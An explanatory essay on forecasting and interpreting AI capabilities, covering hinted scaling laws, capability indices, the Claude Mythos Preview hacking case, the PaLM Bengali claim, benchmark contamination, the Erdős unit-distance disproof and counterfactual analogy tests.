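The hardest case for a forecaster is a test on which every small model scores about zero. To deal with it, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made tests easier by controlled amounts. They call the amount of help the hint level, *H*, and set it in three ways:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At *H* = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
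- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of its words. At *H* = 0.3, the model sees 30% of them.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token of the answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. A program adds *H* times the teacher's logits to those of the small model.

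The researchers removed the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking so that a model could not copy it. At *H* = 0, every method gives the original test.

Their main experiment used Delphi, an open family of models trained with twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, GSM8K scores stayed close to zero until about 10²² FLOPs. When the prompt included half the words of each solution as a hint, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, and a stronger hint had about the same effect as more compute.

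Van Adrichem and colleagues describe both effects with one formula:

accuracy(*C*, *H*) = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*)·σ(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))

*C* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *A* is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, *B* is the lowest, and *F* is a floor where weak models remain. The constants *β*₁ and *β*₂ set the effects of compute and hints, and *β*₃ sets the position of the curve. The researchers fit all six constants to the small models at every hint level. They then entered the large model's compute and set *H* to zero.

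An invented example shows what the hints add. Suppose *A* is 1, *B* and *F* are 0, and accuracy is σ(2*C* + 6*H* − 47):

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint (*H* = 0) | *H* = 0.5 | *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A forecaster who has only the two smaller models learns little from their unhinted scores, because the models would get about zero and two questions right on a test of 250. The hinted scores are much easier to measure. At *H* = 1, accuracy rises from 27% to 73% between the two models. This moves *z* from −1 to 1, so ten times the compute adds 2. For the 10²¹ model, raising the hint level from 0.5 to 1 moves *z* from −2 to 1, so a full hint adds 6. To predict the largest model's score without hints, the forecaster starts from the 10²¹ model's fully hinted *z* of 1, adds 4 for a hundred times more compute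 and subtracts 6 for removing the hint. This gives a *z* of −1, or 27% accuracy.

In the real experiment, the largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within 3 percentage points using logit mixing and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The forecast from a standard scaling law, which uses only the unhinted scores, was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low when they included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

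Masking and truncation do not need a teacher, so the researchers could use them more widely. They averaged the two methods' forecasts and tested the averages on the Delphi, Qwen and Gemma model families, using GSM8K, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult questions). The averaged forecasts beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across the model families and tests, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

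The standard law is a weak baseline here because many different curves fit a few scores near zero. When the researchers fitted it to two small Qwen2.5 models, it forecast nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. They therefore tried other methods, including one that predicts how well the large model will predict the text of the worked solutions, then converts this continuous measure into accuracy. Using only small Delphi models, this method forecast a score near zero and was wrong by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger models from other families made the conversion more accurate, but small errors in the first step still caused large errors in the forecast.

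Not every kind of help makes a forecast possible. Suppose a program simply supplies the correct answer with probability *H*. The expected score is then

*H* + (1 − *H*) × unhinted score

so all models with an unhinted score of zero have identical hinted scores, and the hints provide no new information. Useful hints must reveal differences between models that all seem to fail. The success on GSM8K is therefore evidence that small models differ in some relevant skill before they can solve the problems. That skill may be the ability to follow a partial solution, however, which is not the same as finding one.

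### What a forecaster has to know in advance

The method requires a chosen benchmark, correct worked solutions and a family of uniformly trained models. Only one of the five families in the study, Delphi, was built to measure the effect of scale with a single data recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the error for the other families comes from the method and how much from differences between the models.

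The most accurate GSM8K forecasts also needed a teacher model and repeated training runs. The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saw the solutions and used the same tokens as the Delphi models. A teacher helps because very weak models cannot make much use of a written hint. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even with the whole solution in the prompt. The researchers averaged three training runs at each budget below 10²³ FLOPs. Over nine choices of which small models to include, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used the original single run at most budgets. This fits the evidence that luck in training can make the effect of size hard to see.

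The researchers made all of these forecasts after the largest models already existed. They chose the formula after seeing how scores behaved across whole families, although they fitted its constants only to the small models. The result shows that small runs contained enough information to predict the GSM8K score, which is strong evidence against the idea that no method could have done so. Like the fine-tuning forecasts of Snell and colleagues, it does not refute the sharp-gain claim's narrower point, since extending the original scores still failed.

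Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hints on dangerous abilities. They suggest that for longer tasks, a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. A developer would first need a successful attempt, which may not exist if no current system can do the task.

### Trends across many tests

Averages over many tests are easier to forecast than individual scores. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Gadre and colleagues reported clearer trends when they combined results from dozens of benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, also combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The highest score rose from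 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Even this trend has changed speed. Among models that do not reason in this way, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend from GPT-4's score of 126.2 in March 2023 gives about 146 for June 2026, which is nearly 17 points too low. More recent models have scored above the faster trend. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, whereas extending the faster trend of 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 would give about 168. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2's score later that month.

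Scores on individual tests can change much faster than the index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%. Between November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and June 2026, the highest index score rose by about 9 points, compared with about 8 expected from the trend. The index therefore gave little sign of how much scores on this one test had changed.

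If an average covers 40 tests and one score rises from 10% to 88%, the average rises by only about 2 points. Small improvements on every test could produce the same rise. A forecast of the average therefore does not show which ability will improve, and a model can exceed the trend in one area, as Claude Mythos Preview did at exploiting software flaws.

The index also tracks progress by release date rather than by scale. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data, training methods and the amount of computing they use to answer a question, so neither the index's steady rise nor the leap on FrontierMath shows whether abilities improve sharply with scale. The index also cannot be used to predict an ability that none of its benchmarks measure.

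## Abilities nobody trained for

The untrained-ability claim is partly about abilities that nobody has thought to measure, which forecasters therefore cannot predict. Wei and colleagues write that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks people later put in prompts, and that probably nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can perform.

Bommasani and colleagues see GPT-3's few-shot learning as the latest step in a longer history. In the 1990s, programmers increasingly let an algorithm infer how to do a task from examples, although for language and images they still chose by hand which features of the input it should use. From about 2010, deep networks learned the features as well. GPT-3's training also produced the ability to take on a new task from a prompt. Bommasani and colleagues say this ability was neither trained for nor anticipated. But Wei and colleagues note that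 researchers had already used prompts in this way with earlier models, including GPT-2, although GPT-3 made the method popular.

### Three meanings of "not trained for"

Suppose a model trained only on text can continue a chess game written in standard notation. Someone who says that nobody trained it to play chess could mean any of three things:

- The ability is **untargeted**: nobody chose training data or rewards in order to produce it. A developer who adds a database of games to improve the model's chess has targeted the ability. A developer who downloads much of the web, chess games included, has not.
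- The ability is **data-free**: nothing in the training data had any bearing on it. The model saw no games, rulebooks or articles about chess.
- The ability is **unnoticed**: the training data taught it, but the developers did not know that the data was there.

Records of the developers' decisions would show whether the model's chess ability was untargeted. To show that it was data-free, someone would have to search all the training data and decide what counts as relevant to chess. Whether it was unnoticed depends only on what the developers knew.

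Almost every ability of a model that has only been pre-trained is untargeted, because next-token prediction rewards any skill that helps predict the text, including chess, even if nobody set out to train it.

### Whether the ability came from the data

Rogers and Luccioni consider two meanings of emergence, an ability the model has without relevant training data and an ability whose training data the developers didn't notice, and find neither convincing. In their chess example, ChatGPT produced moves that looked plausible but were often illegal, which is what they would expect from a model trained on the many games available online. If an ability counts as emergent just because the developers were unaware of the relevant data, they write, then training a language model is a "very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

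Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any ability arose without relevant training data. Outsiders cannot search the training data of a commercial model such as ChatGPT. Even with access, researchers in 2024 had no established method for tracing an output to the amount and kind of evidence behind it. New test questions, such as those researchers have written for analogies, can closely resemble old ones. Some relevant text may never have been public. Thousands of researchers had sent their hardest test cases to OpenAI's models, and until spring 2023 OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on them. Rogers and Luccioni therefore argue that learning from the data should be the default explanation for a model's abilities.

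Few-shot learning probably depends on the structure of the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite work by Chan and colleagues suggesting that transformers learn from examples in a prompt only if their training sequences have a similar structure. Ordinary text contains many such sequences, including quizzes, glossaries and lists of translations.

The claim that models have untrained abilities does not require those abilities to arise without relevant training data. Bommasani and colleagues contrast emergence with explicit construction, so a chess skill that a model picks up from games on the web can still count as emergent. Developers also cannot tell from the data alone which skills a model has learned, so they have to test it. ChatGPT had plenty of games to learn from and still made illegal moves. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than guessing on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks,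 although the web presumably contains text relevant to many of them.

A model can also learn from chess games without copying them. If a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁹, ways to play the first ten moves on each side. A training set of 15 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Real games often begin with the same popular openings, but they soon reach positions that no earlier game contains. A model that keeps making legal moves in such positions must be applying something it learned from other positions.

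This reply makes the claim easier to defend but less surprising. Krakauer and colleagues observe that the more information language contains about the world, the weaker claims of emergence become. If abilities learned from data count as emergent, the strength of a claim depends on how far the ability goes beyond the closest material in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni have a strong case against the claim that an ability is independent of the training data, but they do not show how far a model can go beyond that data.

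### How reinforcement learning narrows the claim

It is much harder to tell whether an ability is untargeted in a recent model than in GPT-3. Instruction training had already made the distinction less clear by 2022. Wei and colleagues describe models that could follow instructions for new tasks after fine-tuning on a mixture of other tasks phrased as instructions. Nobody had trained the models on those particular tasks, but the training was meant to make them better at unfamiliar ones.

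Reinforcement learning has narrowed the claim further, especially since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. It has also weakened a contrast that Rogers and Luccioni drew earlier that year between language models and programs that play chess or Go. They argued that new knowledge for a language model has to come from sources that people create. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so developers need a reliable way to check answers but not a written solution to every problem.

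Beren (2026), who works on training language models, writes in the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that large, sudden gains in one skill usually come from this kind of targeted training. Beren's examples are competition mathematics and programming in 2025. In Beren's experience, the main obstacles are building the practice tasks and giving the model enough worked examples to begin succeeding.

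Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only after the model produces one. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has only a 0.06% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds one time in ten, the chance is 99.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on abilities that a model already has in a weak form. Developers may not have trained for that weak form, even if they later trained the model to use the ability reliably.

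If developers reward a model for winning chess games, they are targeting its chess ability. If they reward it for winning at draughts and its chess also improves, that improvement is untargeted only in a narrow sense, because they trained a closely related skill. Someone who tests only the finished model cannot tell which happened.

### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest recent case for the claim that models gain abilities nobody trained for is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Largely because of this ability, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work.

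*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills and attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), also credits the model's coding and reasoning skills.

Hacking involves finding a flaw in a program and then building an attack that exploits it. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed, with some of the browser's defences left out. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

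Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and assesses the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests.

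The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on record across 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have found more flaws only because they searched more. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws when Anthropic gave it standard tools but no specific instructions. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Epoch AI suggests that the model's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

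Mythos Preview's hacking ability built on a skill that earlier models had. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the model as a step up at a time when models were already improving rapidly at security tasks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level ones.

### Which meanings the case meets

Mythos Preview's ability to find previously unknown flaws still depended on knowledge from its training data. Carlini and colleagues argue that if nobody knew about a flaw, it cannot have been in the training data, so a model that finds it is not relying on memory. This is a good argument about individual flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But they also credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and they acknowledge that Mythos Preview used well-understood methods, as most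 human experts do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public information from the internet among the model's training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to published walkthroughs.

Anthropic's researchers were also aware of the ability. They knew that their models had learned about earlier flaws, and they regularly tested the models on about a thousand open-source projects. They may have failed to forecast such a large gain, but they knew about the data behind it.

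It is harder to tell whether the ability was untargeted. Anthropic described the security skills of its models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 as by-products of building generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, however, it assigned a small team to improve the model's ability to find and patch flaws. If Anthropic reused any of that work for the later Mythos Preview, it at least partly targeted that model's skill at finding flaws. The case that the ability was untargeted is stronger for exploiting flaws, where the model improved more.

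Beren suspects that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on attack and defence, but calls this highly speculative and claims no inside information. Beren argues that the model improved far more in security than in most other areas, and that security suits reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic also had test environments from its safety evaluations, which it could have turned into training tasks.

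The uneven improvement is weaker evidence of training on exploits than it seems. An exploit works only if every step succeeds, so when there are many steps, a modest gain in reliability at each one greatly raises the chance of finishing. A general improvement in coding could therefore produce a huge gain in exploitation and a much smaller one on tasks with fewer steps. Attacks are easy to check, but this shows only that Anthropic could have trained the model on them. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement is better evidence than an outsider's guess, though a list of the training tasks would be better still.

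On the available evidence, developers probably did not train models specifically to exploit flaws. "An ability nobody trained for" is the only one of the three meanings of emergence that the case fits, and it fits only in a narrow sense, because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading and writing code, which developers do train for.

The dispute also matters for safety. If general training in programming and reasoning can make a model good at attacking software, developers cannot reliably prevent that ability by leaving attacks out of the training tasks. If Beren is right, leaving them out might help, but other developers could produce the ability deliberately. Beren expects that existing open models could reach about the same level within a year with similar training.

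## Whether the ability was already in the training data

Claude Mythos Preview drew on knowledge of old software flaws to find new ones. Whether an ability like this counts as new depends on how closely the training data must resemble a task for the ability to have already been in the data.

### A ladder of overlap

Training text can overlap with a test question to different degrees. Suppose the question is 347 + 286, and the right answer is 633:

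| The training data contains | Example | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The exact test item | "347 + 286 = 633" | Possibly only memory |
| A reworded item | A story about a farmer who picks 347 apples and 286 pears, 633 pieces of fruit in all | Possibly only memory and the recognition of a familiar problem |
| An item of the same kind | "512 + 139 = 651" | The model can add, but the data demonstrated addition |
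| Text that teaches the method | A textbook page on how to carry digits | The model can apply an explanation |

Test items that appear in the training data, whether exact or reworded, are contamination. They defeat a claim of novelty because the model may answer them correctly without having the ability. Learning from other items of the same kind is ordinary learning, which produces a real ability, though not a new one. If the data contains only explanations of the method, the model has still learned in the ordinary way, but it has learned to do something it never saw done. This allows a modest claim of novelty, though not the claim that nothing in the data was relevant.

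An answer can also be new when the ability is not. A mathematician may prove a new theorem using only methods from textbooks.

### The Bengali claim

In 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast one of the best-known claims that a model had an ability it was not trained for. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator said a Google program adapted by itself to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting it could now translate "all of Bengali".

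The program was PaLM. BuzzFeed News reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell had pointed to Google's paper, which listed Bengali as 0.026% of PaLM's training data. That is about 200 million of 780 billion tokens. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali, and that it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages but not to translate between them.

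Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had claimed more specifically in 2022 that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) checked this in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* by looking through PaLM's training data for translations between English and 44 other languages, including Bengali. They used one program to find passages that mixed English with another language. They used a second to convert each sentence in those passages into a list of numbers representing its meaning, whatever its language, and counted two sentences as a translation pair if their lists were close enough.

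The researchers found more than 30 million pairs, including 43,046 between Bengali and English. Some of these will be mistakes, and the tools may work less well for Bengali than for French, which they used to test the pairs' quality. But Pichai's statement could be true only if all 43,046 were mistakes.

The presence of translations does not show that the model needed them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. They replaced the missing passages with other bilingual text. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian:

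| Model and prompt | Trained with translations | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no examples | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Without examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost more than half its score, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. The larger model could apparently learn to translate from weaker evidence. Even after the researchers removed nearly all non-English text, it scored 17.3 without examples, although only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some non-English text probably remained after filtering.

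Across the less common languages, which include Bengali, the larger model averaged only 2.6 for translation into English without examples, and 2.0 when trained without translations. Neither version could really translate these languages, so the experiment does not show how much the full PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, relied on its Bengali pairs.

The full model did respond strongly to prompting, as Manyika said. When asked to translate English sentences into Bengali, with the languages named in English and no examples, it replied in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. That rose to 99.5% when the prompt named the language in Bengali, and to 100% with five examples. The prompts brought out what PaLM had learned from its Bengali text.

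The translated sentences are examples of the task itself, so the claim that translation was new to the model is wrong, as is the narrator's claim about Bengali. The spokesperson's narrower claim still stands, because no one has shown that the data was chosen to teach PaLM to translate. On that evidence, the ability was untargeted.

### Test questions in other words

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for runs of words that also appear in the test. This has never worked perfectly. Rogers and Luccioni note that OpenAI described the difficulty in its GPT-3 report, and that by 2024 a public index of contamination, meaning test material in training data, had 375 entries. They also cite a study in which GPT models scored higher on old benchmarks than on new ones, as we would expect if the training data were contaminated.

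A search for matching words cannot find a test question that someone has reworded or independently reinvented. Researchers call it soft contamination when training data contains a test question's meaning but not its wording. For example, one programming test includes the task of writing a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a function that does the same thing with different code and variable names.

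The researchers who found this example searched 1% of Olmo 3's main training data, and all the data from its later instruction training, for documents equivalent to the test questions. They converted the questions and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then took the closest 0.1% of documents for each question. A language model judged whether each of up to 100 of these was equivalent to the question. A stronger model checked the matches, and people labelled a sample of 190 to test the method.

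Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found no equivalents for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of 70% of the test questions in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

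To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a test, with worked solutions, and then tested it on both halves:

| Test | Before | After exact copies: copied half | After exact copies: other half | After reworded copies: copied half | After reworded copies: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
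| MBPP | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55% | 54% |

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised the model's score by 17 points on those problems but by only 2 on the rest, which suggests memorisation. On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves of the test, so it must have learned something about MuSR questions in general. That skill did not carry over to a related test of solving mysteries, where scores stayed at about 28%. Training on reworded MBPP problems, however, also raised the model's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

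Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote most of the worked solutions, so some of the improvement may come from imitating its reasoning rather than from the questions.

In a further experiment with a more realistic amount of contamination, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded MuSR questions, four for each question copied. These models scored 13 to 17 points higher than models trained on clean data on the copied questions, and 10 to 11 points higher on the others. The researchers took the rate of four per question from MBPP, the most heavily duplicated of the programming tests, so contamination may add less to scores on other tests.

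These results complicate the sharp-gain claim as well as claims of novelty. Larger models usually train on more text, which contains more reworded test questions. Part of a gain that seems to come from scale may come from those questions, even when developers have removed every exact copy.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but researchers first have to establish that the problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing answers online, as Olson (2025) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, and the executive deleted the post.

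The result that OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 was different. Eighty years earlier, Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8*n* pairs. By choosing better numbers than 65 as the grid grows, Erdős reached

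*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this was unavoidable. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture false. For some fixed positive *δ*, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least

*n*^(1 + *δ*)

unit distances. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

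The proof is correct. Nine mathematicians published a simplified version, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version that assumes only two earlier theorems. The solution cannot have been in the training data, because nobody had found one and most experts believed the conjecture was true.

Many of the ideas behind the disproof were already in print. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of ever larger number systems, which form grids in higher dimensions, and projected the points onto the plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace the main tools to earlier work in number theory. Other mathematicians had used similar series of number systems to design codes and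 pack spheres. The new contributions were applying them to this problem, letting the number systems grow without limit, and two intermediate results that link these systems to unit distances.

Experts disagree about how original the proof is. The number theorist Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, said the model had failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether it recalled those ideas or arrived at them independently.

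Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*

because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible sequences. Ten bits allow about a thousand sequences, and thirty bits about a billion. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. That is a single bit, but a valuable one, since Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Another would be to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than for the 2010 proof of a related Erdős conjecture, but calls this speculation.

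This way of measuring difficulty also suggests measuring novelty by how much a solver would have to add to the published literature. Gowers estimates that the model added a modest amount of information, but human experts had missed it for decades.

### How much the 2026 results establish

OpenAI soon published many more proofs, which suggests that the unit distance proof was not just a lucky case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results in fields from group theory to cryptography, each with a computer-checked proof. The tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports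 that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 barely weaken the overall result. Some of the other papers may repeat work that specialists already know, since a proof checker can confirm that an argument is correct but not that it is original. But it is very unlikely that hundreds of open problems all had overlooked solutions in the training data. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that models can produce solutions their data did not contain.

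They are much weaker evidence of an untrained skill. OpenAI says that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Such a model may still have been trained extensively on mathematics during pre-training and reinforcement learning. To prove that the skill was untrained, OpenAI would have to show that it had left such training out.

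The results also do not show that every method was new. The unit distance proof combined mostly existing tools in a new way. To determine which methods were new, someone would have to compare each of the 722 manuscripts with the literature, which checking a proof by computer does not do.

Even a full search of the published literature may not show where a method came from. Suppose a mathematician tries an unpublished approach with a chatbot, and the developer's next model solves the problem in the same way. The model may have found the approach independently, it may have learned it from that conversation, or an employee may have suggested it in the prompt. In Gowers's terms, such a tip would be a short hint that saves an enormous search. To settle the matter, outsiders would need the training data, the prompts and the company's internal messages, because checking the proof would not show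 who first thought of the method.

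## Whether the ability is general or rests on shortcuts

An ability that came from the training data can still be general, if it carries over to altered and unfamiliar versions of the task.

### Keeping the rule and changing the surface

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this with counterfactual tasks, which keep the rule of a task but change its familiar surface. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 15 is 42 in everyday arithmetic but 43 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same, but nearly all the sums in a model's training text use base 10.

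Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on ordinary and counterfactual versions of tasks that included deduction, programming and drawing. On most tasks, the models did better than random guessing on the counterfactual version but worse than on the ordinary one, so the ability partly carried over and partly depended on the usual conditions.

An altered task may also be harder for everyone, so researchers need to know how people do on it. If the model's score falls much further than people's scores do, that suggests the model's ability is narrow.

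A model that scores lower on altered items may still have the ability in question and lack something else that those items require. Suppose a model spots the rule 95% of the time, then applies it correctly 99% of the time to familiar material and 60% of the time to unfamiliar material. Its score falls from 94% to 57%, although it is just as good at spotting the rule. High scores on altered items are also limited evidence, because they cover only the alterations that researchers tried, and developers may have trained the model on similar ones.

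### The claim that GPT-3 reasons by analogy

The longest dispute over such tests concerns analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave four kinds of analogy problem to people and to GPT-3, which received no solved examples. The people were university students, except on analogies between single words. In one kind of problem, the Digit Matrices, the solver works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of numbers and fills in the last cell. Webb and colleagues invented these puzzles for the study, so GPT-3 could not have seen them before.

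GPT-3 did better than the average student on the Digit Matrices, although the best student got every problem right. It also did better on letter-string problems, where the solver sees one string change and must change another in the same way. GPT-3 and the students mostly did worse on the same kinds of letter-string problem. People did clearly better than GPT-3 only at matching stories with the same pattern of cause and effect. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems.

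New puzzles rule out memorised answers, but they do not show how far the skill extends. The letter strings all relied on the ordinary alphabet, which appears in order countless times on the web. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore shuffled it. The table shows one item from the shuffled alphabet and its equivalent in the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
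| Order of letters | a b c d e f g h i j … u v w x y z | x y l k w b f z t n … p d i c s e |
| Example | f g h i becomes f g h j | b f z t becomes b f z n |
| Question | u v w x becomes? | p d i c becomes? |
| Answer | u v w y | p d i s |

The rule in both versions is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The prompt includes the shuffled alphabet, so a solver can see that *s* follows *c*. A solver that uses the usual order instead would answer *p d i d*.

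Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the most systematic version of this test. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made alphabets out of symbols. On the simplest items, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Melanie Mitchell is also one of the three researchers who listed the five assumptions behind claims of emergence.

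The contrast between people and GPT-4 faded on harder items. When the second string differed from the first in three further ways, such as running backwards or doubling each letter, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%, and neither did much worse with a shuffled alphabet. Both scores were too low for these items to show whose ability is more general.

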